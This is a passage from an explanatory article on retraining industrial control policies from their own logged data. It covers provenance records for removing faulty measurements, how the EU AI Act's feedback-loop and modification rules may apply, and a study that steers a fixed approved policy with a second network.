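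Alarms often come late, so engineers need to know which policies were trained on bad data. Suppose they discover in September that a flow meter was faulty throughout June. Policy 7 ran in June, and the engineers trained policies 8 and 9 on its records. If each record includes the number of the policy that produced it, and each policy has a list of its training records, the engineers can remove the bad entries and retrain policies 8 and 9 on clean data. Without those lists, they would have to discard everything from June onward or hope that the effect was small.

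Removing June's records is not enough if the faulty meter led policy 8 to avoid warm water. The measurements taken under that policy in July were correct, but they cover a narrower range as a result. The engineers can use records of the data's origin to find the gap, but they need data from new operation to fill it.

The same records can hold the action probabilities needed for release tests and the deployment dates that help engineers detect performative change. Recording which version of the limits was in force lets engineers see why previously absent actions appear in the log after someone loosens a limit.

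### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

That duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

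Even then, many industrial controllers will probably fall outside the duty. In the 2024 text, the critical-infrastructure category covers safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A system that protects a power station's boiler from excess pressure could qualify, but a policy that only tunes the boiler's efficiency may not if separate equipment protects the boiler. A controller that cools an ordinary office building almost certainly doesn't qualify.

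The AI Act no longer applies directly to products under the Machinery Regulation, but the European Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under that regulation, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, quotes the amendment's reason for the change, which is to simplify the rules through a "sectoral approach". Rules on retraining a packing robot are therefore more likely to come under the Machinery Regulation.

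It is also unclear whether the cycle counts as continued learning. Engineers replace the policy between rounds but don't change it while it runs, so a company might argue that each replacement is a new version of a system that doesn't learn. Either way, each policy shapes the data used to train the next. The phrase "biased outputs" also fits plants poorly. It would cover a soft sensor trained on its own estimates more clearly than a controller that never tries 8 °C.

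Under the Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A company that retrains a high-risk controller every month therefore has good reason to state at the outset which data it will use, which tests each policy must pass and which limits retraining can't alter.

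Where every change needs fresh approval, engineers may prefer to leave the approved policy alone and steer it from outside. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, combine a fixed policy $\pi_\theta$ with a second network $\rho$ that represents a new goal:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_\theta(a\mid s)^{\alpha}\,\rho(a\mid s)^{1-\alpha}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much influence the approved policy keeps. The more certain of the two networks also counts for more, so the protection depends on the second network being uncertain when it is wrong. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the approved policy favours 6 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the second network wrongly favours 8 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The combination centres on 6.4 °C. If the second network's standard deviation is 0.2 °C instead, the centre moves to 7.7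 °C.

Steering helped in four of 12 combinations of simulated robot and goal, made no clear difference in five and did harm in three. When Hossain and colleagues degraded the second network, the combined policy stayed close to the approved one, while a simple average of the two collapsed. In nine further tests on data that included expert performance, steering did harm at every setting they tried. This method never changes the approved network's weights, but it does change the plant's behaviour, so an assessor who approved the original would still have to examine the combination.
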